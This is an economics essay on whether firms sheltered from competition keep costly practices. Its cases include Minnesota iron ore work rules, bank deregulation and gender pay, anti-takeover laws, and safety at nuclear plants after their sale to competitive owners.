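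In 1978 Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20 percent more in Chicago than local ones. Then steel production fell sharply on both sides of the Atlantic. The price Brazilian exporters got for ore sent to Europe dropped by over 25 percent between 1982 and 1984, and importers began offering Brazilian ore in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than Minnesota's. Minnesota's pellet output had already fallen by about half between 1980 and 1982. All eight of the state's pellet mines closed for a time while their owners considered shutting them for good.

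### Who could repair what

Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to do simple repairs on their own machines, such as replacing a fuse, tightening a bolt or jump-starting a truck. When the repair staff arrived, the operators couldn't help them. Wirtz (2003) notes in *Mining for Missing Links* that even changing light bulbs and windshield wipers counted as repair work. The repair staff had close to 30 job classifications, and a welder who came across a pipefitter's task had to wait for a pipefitter, even if he could have done it himself. Only certain workers could use some tools, including hammers and screwdrivers.

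These rules wasted equipment and materials as well as labor. The mines employed more people than they needed, and repair staff accounted for about half of all hours at the three Minnesota mines for which Schmitz had figures. Machines also stood idle until the right person arrived. Truck drivers changed shifts at a fixed point called the "dry" instead of at the truck, which could waste 15 to 30 minutes, or 3 to 6 percent of an eight-hour shift. Meanwhile, the pellet furnaces, which run at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, kept burning fuel.

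Narrowly defined jobs required more workers, which suited the miners' union, the United Steelworkers, but managers had designed the system. Wirtz traces it to the steel industry around 1900, where employers influenced by the engineer Frederick Taylor split work into specialized tasks, partly to keep skilled mechanics dependent on them. Workers opposed the system at first, but over time they came to defend it and managers came to oppose it.

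The union's members also had good pay and benefits. Local towns collected a tax of about 10 percent of the value of the ore. Schmitz had little information on what managers and owners received, but thought they probably did well too.

### What the mines changed

When their mines were threatened with closure, many miners began to ignore the old boundaries between jobs without waiting for a new contract. Later contracts formally changed the rules and introduced profit sharing and joint teams of workers and managers. Operators could now do simple maintenance. Millwrights took over work that had belonged to plumbers, pipefitters, welders and mechanics, and at some mines the number of different repair jobs fell from the upper 20s to the low single digits.

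Labor productivity hardly changed in the 1970s, then more than doubled in Minnesota's pellet mines between 1980 and 1987. The Canadian industry followed a similar pattern. Canadian materials productivity rose by nearly 60 percent from its 1981 level. Schmitz estimates, more roughly, that US materials productivity rose by about 25 percent between 1982 and 1987.

Canadian TFP peaked in the 1980s at 48 percent above its 1981 level. With input prices unchanged, that would lower unit cost by about 32 percent, since 1/1.48 is about 0.68. Even if changes in work rules account for only half of this saving, the old rules had raised the mines' unit cost by several times the 3 percent that the inspector adds to the furniture maker's.

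The savings pushed Brazilian ore back out of the Great Lakes market, but they didn't protect the mines permanently. Minorca, one of the eight Minnesota mines, has since shut down with about three decades of ore left, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *We don't want to lose this mine*. The mines face two problems that better work rules can't fix. KAXE's *This time is different* (2026) reports that new steel plants mostly use electric furnaces, which need a kind of pellet that most of the region's mines don't make. Foreign ore is also cheaper, partly because it contains more iron.

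### Why Schmitz credited the work rules

To find out how much closures had contributed, Schmitz divided the growth in Minnesota's tons per hour into four parts. The first is the improvement within each mine, assuming that it kept its 1980 share of the industry's hours. The other three come from hours moving to mines that were already more productive, hours moving to mines that improved more, and closures.

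| Minnesota pellet mines, compared with 1980 | 1984 | 1987 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in tons per hour | 55.1% | 121.5% | 119.9% |
| Share from improvement within mines | 93% | 77% | 101% |
| Share from hours moving to better mines | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Share from hours moving to mines that improved more | 1% | 14% | −7% |
| Share from closures | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Mine closures never accounted for more than 7 percent of the productivity gain. Butler, the first mine to close, was small and had been about as productive as the average mine in 1980, so its closure barely changed the industry's productivity. As with the concrete plants, improvements at the mines that stayed open mattered far more than the closing of less productive ones.

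The mines hadn't bought much new equipment either, since investment was at a record low relative to output. American steelmakers adopted far more new technology in the same years, yet their labor productivity rose by only 63 percent between 1980 and 1988, compared with 103 percent in iron ore. The workforce became only slightly more skilled. In Canada, hours worked fell by 46 percent between 1981 and 1990, while hours adjusted for workers' age and education fell by 43 percent, so skill per hour worked, by this measure, rose by about 6 percent.

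Nor did each miner simply have more to work with. Canadian labor productivity in 1988 was 1.78 times its 1981 level, which Schmitz breaks down as

1.46 (TFP) × 1.10 (more materials per hour) × 1.11 (more capital per hour).

However, ruling out other causes is weaker evidence than identifying the actual cause. Schmitz mentions many small technical improvements, such as better blasting and computers for dispatching trucks, and says he couldn't practically assess them all. In American copper mining, labor productivity tripled between 1975 and 1995, and over three-quarters of the increase came from improvements within individual mines. Aydin and Tilton (2000), in *Mineral endowment, labor productivity, and comparative advantage in mining*, take this as evidence that new technology and innovation are important. So a mine's productivity can improve for reasons other than its work rules.

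The direct evidence on iron ore is better. Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, estimated that for every five operators allowed to look after their own machines, it would need two fewer repair workers. The repair staff's share of Minntac's hours fell from just over half to about 28 percent, while total employment halved and output returned to its earlier level. In a mine that started with 100 workers, repair staff would fall from about 53 to 14 and other staff from 47 to 36, so nearly four-fifths of the lost jobs would be in repair.

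Fuel use also fits the idea that machines had been waiting for repairs. American mines produced 45 percent more ore in 1987 than in 1982, but used only about 3 percent more furnace fuel and over 15 percent less vehicle fuel. Electricity use rose slightly faster than output. One would expect this pattern if operators had left furnaces and trucks running during stoppages but switched off electric machines. But 1982 was a slump year, and a furnace uses less fuel per ton when it is busy, so the recovery alone would probably have produced some of the saving.

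Mines that changed their work rules most tended to gain the most productivity. Minntac made the most sweeping changes among the unionized Minnesota mines in the 1980s and had the fastest productivity growth. The Reserve mine closed and reopened in 1990 without a union. Within a few years it was producing about four times as much per hour as in 1980, while the others had reached three times or less. With so few mines, these comparisons can't separate the effect of work rules from the effects of other changes that came with a new owner or workforce. When Wirtz asked how much of the gain came from the rules, Schmitz implied that it was a lot but said "it's hard to come up with an exact number."

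### Countries with and without a threat

The slump in steel hit some iron ore producers harder than others. Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2002) report in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* that steel output fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. High shipping costs kept most of the pressure on mines near the shrinking markets. Brazil is also on the Atlantic, but its low costs let it sell elsewhere.

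An earlier version, *Threats to Industry Survival and Labor Productivity* (Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, 2000), grouped countries by how likely their mines were to close. Over the decade, productivity typically rose by 50 to 100 percent where the threat of closure was large, but little or not at all where there was no threat. The large gains again came mainly from existing mines getting more out of the technology they already had. The charts in the Minneapolis Fed's *A Striking Relationship* put Canada, France, South Africa, Sweden and the United States in the threatened group, and Australia, Brazil and India in the other.

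Evidence from Robe River, an Australian mine, suggests that mines in the second group still had room to improve, even if their costs were low to begin with. The mine's new owners replaced the senior managers and abolished the restrictive work practices on July 31, 1986, although the industry was not in crisis. The union and the regional government resisted for some months, but management won on most points. Over the next five years, output rose by about 75 percent and labor productivity tripled.

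No other Australian mine tried this for many years. Robe River's neighbors may therefore have passed up large savings while business was good. But the episode also shows that determined owners can end a costly practice without new competition.

### Bargaining over the profits

Schmitz thought it vastly incomplete at best to explain the rules as a perk that let miners take part of the mines' profits as rest. Workers who wanted rest had no reason to idle the machines too, and he described the result as "money being flushed down the toilet." Perhaps the two sides couldn't agree on how to divide the savings or didn't trust each other to honor a deal. They may also have feared that the towns would raise their taxes.

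Greenwood and Weiss (2018), in *Mining Surplus*, offer an explanation in which neither side wastes money from its own point of view. Their model has one mining firm with no competitors and one union. The union cares about its members' wages and how hard they have to work, but also about how many members it has. The two sides choose wages, effort, employment, materials and capital so as to maximize

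the firm's profit × the union's welfare.

This is a standard formula for a bargain between equally strong parties who would both get nothing if talks failed. It gives each side a share of the monopoly profit, and the union takes part of its share as extra jobs.

The price of ore in the model is √(D/output), where D is the strength of demand. Greenwood and Weiss represent Brazilian competition as a fall in D from 1 to 0.2. If output stayed the same, the price and the firm's revenue would both fall by 55 percent, since √0.2 is about 0.45. With less to share, the union accepts fewer jobs. Greenwood and Weiss compare the model with Canadian data and with a version in which firms hire from a competitive labor market without a union.

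| Change after the crisis | Canadian data | Model with union | Competitive labor market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | +68% | +68% | +3% |
| TFP | +42% | +42% | +1% |
| Wages, relative to trend | −17% | −20% | 0% |
| Output | −8% | −9% | −44% |
| Employment (hours) | −45% | −46% | −45% |
| Price of ore | −51% | −52% | −3% |

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Greenwood and Weiss chose seven of the model's parameters to match eight figures. One of the chosen values is also hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of miners, with each working as hard as before, would raise total labor services by only about 3.5 percent (2^0.05 is about 1.035). If extra miners contribute that little, halving their number is bound to look like a large productivity gain. Effort per worker hardly affects the result, since Greenwood and Weiss's figures imply that it rose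 by only about 2 percent.

A different model, in which the mines and the union agree on wages and effort and the firm then decides how many people to hire, fits the data about as well. The data therefore can't show exactly how the two sides negotiated. They do suggest that the union cared about jobs, because this alternative model has difficulty matching the data otherwise.

A dispute at Minntac supports this too. Management wanted drivers to hand over to the next driver at the truck and offered to pay them for the extra time it took to get back. The union objected that this would lengthen the working day. The arbitrator had an estimate that the change would save labor equal to four jobs, and sided with management in 1987.

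Greenwood and Weiss treat the whole cost of the rules as slack, because the union got something it valued in return. Schmitz thinks a good part of it was waste that benefited nobody. On either view, a costly practice with powerful supporters lasted as long as profits could pay for it, and the mines dropped most of it when they faced closure. The law did not require these rules, as it did many of the safety rules that survived when nuclear power stations passed to competitive owners.

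The constituency mattered because it could make change expensive. Greenwood and Weiss describe how the guitar maker C. F. Martin refused to accept a new union's work rules in 1977. The resulting strike lasted eight months, and output fell from roughly 50 guitars a day to six. A firm with comfortable profits may prefer to accept the rules. A furniture maker's inspector has no comparable way to defend the inspections.

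### Whether a sheltered market can teach anything

The slack argument is about firms under competition, and these mines faced little competition for most of their history. They had local rivals, but an entrant would have had to mine the same deposits, deal with the same union and pay taxes to the same towns. Inland Steel opened the Minorca mine in the late 1970s under essentially the same contract as everyone else. The work rules were therefore a cost that all the mines shared, so their long survival is weak evidence about a firm that bears a cost its rivals don't.

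Tire makers in Akron, Ohio, are closer to that case. Greenwood and Weiss report that in 1935, when the rubber workers' union formed there, Ohio's tire plants produced 74 percent more value per hour than plants elsewhere. By 1947 they produced 8 percent less. The union had slowed the pace of work and kept a six-hour day that plants elsewhere didn't have. Tire makers responded by moving production out of Akron, but mining companies can't move an ore deposit.

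Work rules in the car industry lasted longest at plants making large cars and trucks, which faced less competition from imports, according to a 1986 study that Schmitz cites. He also mentions that the largest American railroads loosened their rules very little after deregulation, and infers that competition can't have increased that much. This inference is circular, since costly rules might equally have survived stronger competition.

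Gold mining is a better test of whether slack occurs only in sheltered markets. Gold is cheap to ship relative to its value, and no producer controls more than a few percent of the new supply, so each company must accept the world price. Borenstein and Farrell (1999), in *Do Investors Forecast Fat Firms*, looked for waste in these companies by comparing their stock market values with the price of gold.

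Suppose a company mines a million ounces of gold a year whatever the price. An increase from $300 to $400 an ounce brings in another $100 million, and so does an increase from $400 to $500. If the company can also open new mines when gold is expensive, the second increase should be worth more than the first. A company that maximizes its value should therefore gain at least as much from each $100 increase as from the one before.

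For nearly half of the 17 companies that Borenstein and Farrell studied, a rise in the gold price added significantly less to stock market value when gold was already expensive. They interpret this as a sign that investors expected the companies to waste part of their new wealth. If a $1 rise in the gold price adds $10 million to a company's value when gold is cheap but only $7 million when it is expensive, at least 30 percent of the additional wealth is lost.

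The relationship could also flatten without waste. The option to open a new mine is worth less when future prices are more predictable, so this could happen if gold prices became much more predictable when they were high. Borenstein and Farrell think the opposite is more likely, because gold tends to be expensive in uncertain times.

If this is right, firms can have slack even when they have no control over prices. A gold company with rich deposits earns more than its costs because its rivals can't copy the deposits. It can spend some of the difference on an inspector or waste it, but a company whose ore barely covers the cost of extraction can't do either.

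## Banks and takeover-protected firms: what sheltered managers spent

A gold company with rich deposits or a bank with few local rivals can spend its extra profit on almost anything. This freedom alone doesn't establish the slack argument, because managers who could afford a costly practice may prefer to spend the money on something else. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Economists now use the term "quiet-life hypothesis" for the idea that managers under little pressure avoid hard work and difficult decisions instead of earning as much as they can.

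### Banks with few rivals

Banks sell much the same services in many separate local markets, some with many competitors and some with few. Berger and Hannan (1998), in *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry*, used these differences to test whether banks let their costs rise in concentrated markets, where a few banks have most of the business. According to the working-paper version, the banks in their sample held over two-thirds of all US banking assets, and the study controlled for region, state regulation, size and corporate governance. They estimated that the extra costs in concentrated markets were several times larger than the loss from monopoly prices, as Leibenstein would have expected.

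High costs don't prove that managers were enjoying a quiet life. A bank may spend money to protect its position, for instance by lobbying against new branches, or an incompetent manager may work hard and keep his job because no rival exposes him.

Later studies of banks found the opposite. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara, in *The cost of market power in banking*, studied the 15 countries then in the European Union from 1993 to 2002 and found that banks with more market power had lower excess costs. They estimated the loss from market power in 2002 at 0.54 percent of GDP, and thought the gain from reducing market power would outweigh the loss of cost efficiency. But low costs can also help a bank attract customers and gain market power, which could hide any tendency for market power to make managers lax about costs.

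The usual measure of market power, the Lerner index, is price minus marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), divided by price. This measure makes wasteful banks look less powerful than they are. A bank that charges $10 for a service that costs it $8 scores 0.2, but if it could have supplied the service for $7, it had the power to score 0.3. In *Enjoying the quiet life under deregulation?*, Koetter, Kolari and Spierdijk corrected the index for this. They also used instrumental variables, as Backus did for concrete plants, to deal with the effect of efficiency on market power. For a large sample of US banks, they rejected the quiet-life hypothesis for costs.

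The evidence on banks' total costs is therefore mixed. Studies of specific things managers might spend money on, such as higher pay for people they like, may be more informative.

### Becker's theory of discrimination

Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* treats prejudice as something an employer pays for. In Becker's model, an employer who dislikes hiring women acts as if a woman paid a wage of w cost him w × (1 + d), where d measures the strength of his dislike. Suppose men earn $25 an hour and equally productive women earn $20. An employer with a d of 0.5 acts as if a woman cost $30 an hour, so he hires men, as does any employer with a d above 0.25.

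His preference is a costly practice, like the furniture maker's inspections. Say a rival makes a chair for $90 with an all-female workforce, including $27 in wages. An all-male workforce costs 25 percent more, or $33.75, which raises the cost of a chair to $96.75. The discriminating firm still earns $3.25 on a chair that sells for $100, but it loses $4.75 if the price is $92.

*Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black 1999) summarizes the theory that employers who don't discriminate can eventually drive out those who do, which shrinks the wage gap. Where competition is weak, discriminating employers can stay in business indefinitely. The theory applies to employers' own prejudice, not to their customers'. If customers will pay more to be served by men, hiring men brings in revenue, and competition gives a firm no reason to stop.

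Becker's prediction is hard to test because employers rarely admit to discriminating, and men and women may differ in ways that surveys miss. Black cites a study of banks in New Jersey and Pennsylvania by Orley Ashenfelter and Timothy Hannan, who found that banks in more concentrated markets employed a smaller share of women. This fits Becker's prediction, but concentrated markets could also differ in other ways, such as the jobs banks offer or how many women are looking for work. Black also cites a study that found that, among firms with market power, those with more women earned higher profits, which suggests that hiring fewer women cost firms money.

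### What happened when states let banks compete

Changes in banking law allowed a better test. Until the 1970s, only 12 states let banks open branches freely statewide. The others lifted their restrictions over the next 25 years, so banks in some states faced new rivals years before banks elsewhere. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) studied how this affected wages.

Average pay in banking rose from about $30,000 in 1976 to about $40,000 in 1996, after inflation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Black and Strahan instead measured the gap between bank workers' pay and other workers' pay in the same state, then compared how that gap changed in states that had deregulated and states that had not. If bank pay rises by 2 percent and other pay by 5 percent in a deregulated state, while both rise by 5 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect of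 deregulation is a 3 percent fall in bank pay.

By this method, deregulation lowered men's wages in banking by about 12 percent and women's by about 3 percent. A man earning $50,000 would drop to $44,000 and a woman earning $30,000 to $29,100, raising her pay from 60 to 66 percent of his. Women's share of managerial jobs also rose by about 4 percentage points, or a tenth of its average level.

The drop in wages suggests that sheltered banks had been sharing their profits with employees, and had given men a larger share. Black and Strahan found that changes in workers' measured skills couldn't explain the drop. Banking's share of employment didn't fall significantly either, so banks probably didn't cut pay simply because they needed fewer workers.

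It is less certain that the men's extra pay came from prejudice. Men may have had more bargaining power, perhaps because more of them held senior jobs or had been at the bank longer, and used it to get a share of the bank's profits, as the iron miners did through their union. If so, men's pay would have fallen most even if no banker disliked women. The rise in women's share of managerial jobs fits Becker's theory better, because men's bargaining over profits doesn't by itself explain why banks promoted more women once they faced competition.

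Black and Elizabeth Brainerd found a similar pattern in manufacturing between 1977 and 1994. They compared concentrated industries, where employers had been able to afford discrimination, with industries that were already competitive. When imports' share of the market rose by 10 percentage points, the wage gap between men and women, adjusted for education, age and race, fell by about 6.6 percent in concentrated industries relative to competitive ones. Over the whole period, this effect accounts for about 0.034 of the 0.14 decline in the log wage gap, or roughly a quarter. Imports also hurt women's relative pay in other ways, and this harm outweighed the gain.

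*Rent Sharing and Gender Discrimination in Collegiate Athletics* also supports Becker. It used the Bowl Championship Series, which gave some American colleges market power in football, and found that a larger market share reduced the ratio of women to men among coaches.

Black and Strahan's wage data came from a survey of individual workers, so this evidence does not establish whether the banks that paid men extra stopped doing so or lost business to banks that never had. The preference raised men's pay and pleased the managers who indulged it, yet much of it disappeared during their working lives.

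### When a takeover is the threat

Becker's employer can also lose his firm to a takeover while keeping all his customers. Suppose a company could earn $10 million a year, but its managers' preferences reduce this to $7 million. If investors pay ten times annual profit, the company is worth $70 million under its present managers and $100 million without their preferences. A buyer can offer the shareholders $85 million, replace the managers and make $15 million. Shareholders can be better off accepting a hostile takeover, which the managers oppose, even if the old practices could have survived competition indefinitely.

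Managers of large American companies have good reason to disagree with their shareholders about costs. In one sample of large public firms, 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the company. A chief executive with a 2 percent stake loses only $20,000 from a practice that costs shareholders $1 million.

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder. Buyers often paid for a takeover by selling some of the company's assets. The laws made a buyer with a large stake wait three to five years before selling assets or merging with the company, unless the board had agreed beforehand. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from shareholders.

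A state's takeover law covers companies registered in that state, which often have their factories elsewhere. For example, two factories in New York might belong to companies registered in Delaware and California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company's managers gained protection, although both factories faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan made many such comparisons, using about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

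| | Average level | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wage | $7.60 | +1.3% |
| Wages in head offices and other support offices | not given | about +4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | 9% | −2.5 points |
| Yearly chance that a plant is newly built or bought | 6.5% | −1.9 points |
| Plant's productivity rank within its industry | not given | −1.3 percentiles |
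| Return on capital | 21% | −0.8 points |

Capital spending and the overall size of firms didn't change significantly. Sheltered managers opened fewer plants and closed fewer, whereas managers who wanted to build empires would have opened more. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life. Closing a plant means layoffs and perhaps a fight with a union, while opening one means learning a new business and upsetting colleagues who wanted the money for something else. Higher wages may also help managers avoid conflict with their workers.

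Head-office staff, however, grew by roughly 9 to 12 percent, which fits Williamson's theory. But the office figures cover only four years between 1977 and 1992 and don't include office locations, so Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't control for local economic changes as they did for factories.

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that protecting workers "did not 'pay for itself.'" Productivity fell, and the drop was largest two years or more after a law. If higher pay had made workers more loyal or more willing to learn skills useful only at their own firm, productivity should have risen, at least after a few years. The productivity measure used the wage bill as the labor input, so a pay rise alone could have lowered measured productivity, but the results were similar when they used hours of work.

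The effect is small in dollar terms. The average plant had capital of about $29.6 million and sales of $58.8 million, so a drop of 0.8 percentage points in its return on capital is about $237,000 a year, or 0.4 percent of sales. This figure excludes the extra spending on head offices, which isn't in the plants' accounts.

### Protected managers in competitive industries

Laws that protect firms from takeover remove one kind of pressure, but competitors may still keep a firm's costs down. In their 2010 article *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller compared firms in competitive and concentrated industries after states passed these laws. Operating performance fell significantly in concentrated industries but did not change significantly in competitive ones. Wages, overhead and other input costs rose only where competition was weak.

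Giroud and Mueller, in *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, later found the same contrast without relying on the laws. Firms whose shareholders had little power over managers had lower labor productivity and higher input costs, and made worse acquisitions, but only in noncompetitive industries. Activist hedge funds were also more likely to target such firms in those industries, presumably because there was more waste to remove.

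These results count against the slack argument. They suggest that managers need protection from competitors as well as shareholders before they can spend much more on what they like. But they don't show that competitive industries have no slack. Firms in those industries may have had the same slack before and after a law protected them from takeovers, and an increase too small to detect could still be enough to pay for a cheap practice.

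### Doubts about the takeover laws

Many legal scholars think the laws hardly changed anything, because managers already had a stronger defense, the "poison pill". It lets a company's other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile buyer acquires more than a certain stake. If a buyer holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the other shareholders buy another 80, the buyer's stake falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Delaware's highest court approved the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. A board can adopt a pill within a day, so these scholars say that even a company without one has a "shadow pill".

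Bertrand and Mullainathan found similar results when they left out companies registered in Delaware, where the poison pill's legal status was clearest. If the pill had made Delaware's takeover law useless but not other states' laws, leaving out Delaware should have made the estimates larger. The law may therefore have mattered in Delaware too, or something other than the laws may have affected all of these companies.

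Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, accepted part of the legal scholars' criticism. A law's effect depends on the firm's other takeover defenses and on how courts have ruled, and some companies had lobbied for the laws that protected them. People called Arizona's law the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had practically written it. Karpoff and Wittry tested seven measures from company accounts. When they controlled only for firm age and size, all seven appeared to change after business combination laws. When they accounted for the legal context, only three did, including overhead. The estimated rise in overhead was 1.1 percent of assets, compared with 1.8 percent in the simpler test.

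They also argued that directors who use a pill to block a good offer may damage their own careers, so a law that blocks the offer for them could still add protection. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, finds this hard to believe. Managers also have to refuse the buyer's offer under a business combination law, and shareholders have no obvious reason to resent that refusal less.

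Baker also questions the statistical method. When states pass laws in different years, the usual calculation sometimes compares newly protected firms with firms that were already protected. Suppose a law raises a firm's annual overhead above its original level by $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $3 million in the third. One state passes it in year 1 and another in year 3. Between years 2 and 3, overhead rises by $1 million in both states, so the comparison shows no effect, although the law raised costs in both.

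Correcting this error didn't strengthen the earlier findings, although the error usually makes a growing effect look too small. When Baker retested Karpoff and Wittry's seven measures using only comparison firms that a law hadn't already affected, most estimates for business combination laws were close to zero. Where they weren't, the firms had generally begun to diverge before the law passed. The usual method adds up the differences before and after a law without showing when they arose, so researchers can mistake a change that was already under way for an effect of the law.

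Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no early changes in wages or productivity. But in the year before a law, firms that were about to gain protection were 1.7 percentage points more likely to add a plant, a difference more than four times its standard error. They took this as a sign that openings had not begun to fall early, though part of the later drop may have been the end of an unusual burst of building and buying. Some of their other results also weaken in stricter tests. The rise in production workers' wages was half as large and no longer statistically significant when they compared only firms in states that eventually passed a law, and the fall in the return on capital nearly vanished when they let economic conditions affect large and small plants differently.

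Baker's results have limits too. He used company accounts, which don't record plant closures or production workers' wages, so he didn't retest the best evidence for the quiet life. He also didn't compare competitive and concentrated industries, as Giroud and Mueller did. Some of his estimates are too imprecise to rule out the effects earlier researchers reported. In one of his tests of laws that expressly allow the poison pill, the estimated effect on overhead is zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percent of assets to a rise of 2.7 percent. Karpoff and Wittry's estimate for the same laws, a rise of 1.2 percent, is well within that interval.

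The size of the wage and productivity effects is therefore uncertain, and the laws may have had no effect. Giroud and Mueller's 2010 comparison depends on the same laws and has the same weakness. Their later paper doesn't have this weakness, but firms partly choose how much power to give their shareholders, and badly run firms may choose to give them less. The evidence from bank deregulation is stronger because letting banks open branches clearly increased competition. The same statistical problem can still arise there, since states deregulated in different years.

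### Practices that managers value and customers don't pay for

If the quiet-life hypothesis is right, managers with slack won't necessarily spend it on inspections. An inspector delays shipments, finds fault with people's work and brings the manager problems that could have gone unnoticed. A manager who wants peace may prefer to pay everyone a little more. Protected managers seem to have spent their slack on things that made their working lives more pleasant, such as higher pay for colleagues and more office staff.

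The same reluctance could protect existing inspections. Protected managers opened fewer plants but also closed fewer, and dismissing an inspector, like closing a plant, is unpleasant. If so, slack should preserve an established practice better than it encourages a new one. This is only an analogy, since none of these studies covered inspections, and it would fail if ending the inspections were easier than putting up with them.

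A manager who believes in inspections and owns only 2 percent of the furniture company can insist on them at little cost to himself, as long as the shareholders don't replace him and the price of chairs stays high enough. But the bankers who favored men presumably valued that practice too, and they gave up much of it when new rivals arrived. Competition puts a firm at a disadvantage when customers won't pay for its costly practices, whether those practices are admirable or unjust.

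Protection against takeovers may not free enough money for even a committed manager to pay for a costly practice. The furniture maker's inspector costs $2.70 on a chair that sells for $100. After an anti-takeover law, the average plant's return fell by the equivalent of about 0.4 percent of sales, or 40 cents a chair, which would pay for about a seventh of the inspector. The manager would have to take the rest from slack that the firm had before the law, which probably already benefits other people in the firm.

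## Nuclear power stations sold to competitive owners: what happened to safety

In the late 1990s, American electric utilities began selling nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete for their revenue. Safety is costly, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, commissioned a study of deregulation in three other industries (Meiller 2001, *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape*). Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales.

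### From guaranteed costs to market prices

A regulated utility was the only supplier in its area, and a state commission set its rates to cover its operating costs plus a return on its investment. When a reactor stood idle, the utility ran more expensive coal or gas plants, and its customers usually paid the difference. If the utility cut its costs, the commission lowered its rates at the next review. Shanefelter (2008), in *Restructuring, Ownership and Efficiency*, points out that this left a utility little reason to save. A company that sells power at market prices keeps its savings and bears its losses.

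Utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors between 1999 and 2007, and a few large companies came to control many of them. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram 2012) associates these changes with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly from shorter outages. A draft of the paper (Davis and Wolfram 2011) tracked each reactor's monthly output from 1970 to 2009, controlling for lasting differences between reactors and industry-wide changes. After a sale, output rose by about 10 percentage points of design capacity relative to unsold reactors. Sold reactors also ran about 13 more days a year. The size of the owner's fleet explained little of the gain. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney 2019) confirmed the rise in output with more years of data.

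The sold reactors had performed poorly before the sales, however. Ten reactors had outages of a year or more in 1996–98, and utilities later sold seven of them, so part of the recovery would probably have happened without the sales. When Davis and Wolfram excluded the long outages, the gain was smaller but still large. In nearly every state, utilities sold either all of the reactors or none, so they had little opportunity to select those with the best prospects. But this also meant that most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the others were in the South, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between the regions.

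### Whether safety improved

Hausman used the same kind of comparison for safety. Her summary of the study (Hausman 2014) covers four measures: initiating events (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold plants relative to plants that were not sold. The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but they held up when she changed the method of calculation.

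The extra output makes this result more impressive. A reactor that runs 90 percent of the time instead of 80 has an eighth more hours in which something can go wrong, so it should have about an eighth more malfunctions if nothing else changes.

In Davis and Wolfram's draft, the average reactor had 0.73 automatic emergency shutdowns a year between 1999 and 2009. They estimated that a sale reduced this rate by about 30 percent, but if sales had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 9 percent of the time. Emergency shutdowns were becoming rarer across the industry, and the raw figures for sold and unsold reactors hardly diverged.

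*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) repeated Hausman's analysis of initiating events after correcting what Lei and Tsai considered errors in the data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). It is therefore doubtful that the sales made reactors safer. It is better supported that the sales didn't make reactors noticeably less safe, since neither side found a deterioration.

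Workers' radiation exposure and the number of enforcement actions are also imperfect measures of safety. Workers probably receive much of their radiation during refueling and repairs, so shorter outages could reduce their exposure even if nobody took more care. The number of enforcement actions depends partly on how strict the inspectors are.

### What an idle reactor costs

Spending on safety can pay for itself at a nuclear plant because many of the faults that endanger people also stop production. Davis and Wolfram consider a typical two-reactor plant with a capacity of 2,000 megawatts. If it sells power at $60 a megawatt-hour, it takes in $120,000 an hour and spends about $14,000 of that on fuel. Most other costs continue during an outage, so each idle hour costs the owner about $106,000.

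A plant with 800 workers who earn $103,000 each has a wage bill of $82.4 million, so cutting the staff by 15 percent saves the owner about $12.4 million a year. The plant earns that much profit in 117 hours of operation. If the smaller staff misses faults that shut the plant for five more days a year, the owner gains nothing. A regulated utility had less reason to make this calculation, because its customers paid for both the staff and the outage.

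The same calculation can discourage inspections that require shutting down the reactor. StoneTurn, a consultancy, uses the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a case study in a history of nuclear safety and health. In late 2001, the plant's managers persuaded the NRC to let them postpone an inspection that required a shutdown. When workers inspected the reactor in early 2002, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Utilities still owned the plant, so the sales did not cause this, but a competitive owner has at least as strong a reason to wait. The damage had built up without causing an emergency shutdown, so counting emergency shutdowns would not have revealed it.

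The shorter outages after the sales are hard to interpret. Owners do much of their inspection and repair while a reactor is shut down for refueling, so they may have finished sooner by planning the work better or by checking less.

### Rules that every reactor owner has to follow

The NRC's rules apply to every reactor, whoever owns it, so an owner can't legally undercut another by skipping a required inspection. The rules also strengthen the financial reason for safety, because the NRC can close a plant it considers unsafe, and the owner then loses revenue. Hausman's explanation for her results relies on this power to close plants, and she warns that the results might not hold if regulation became less strict.

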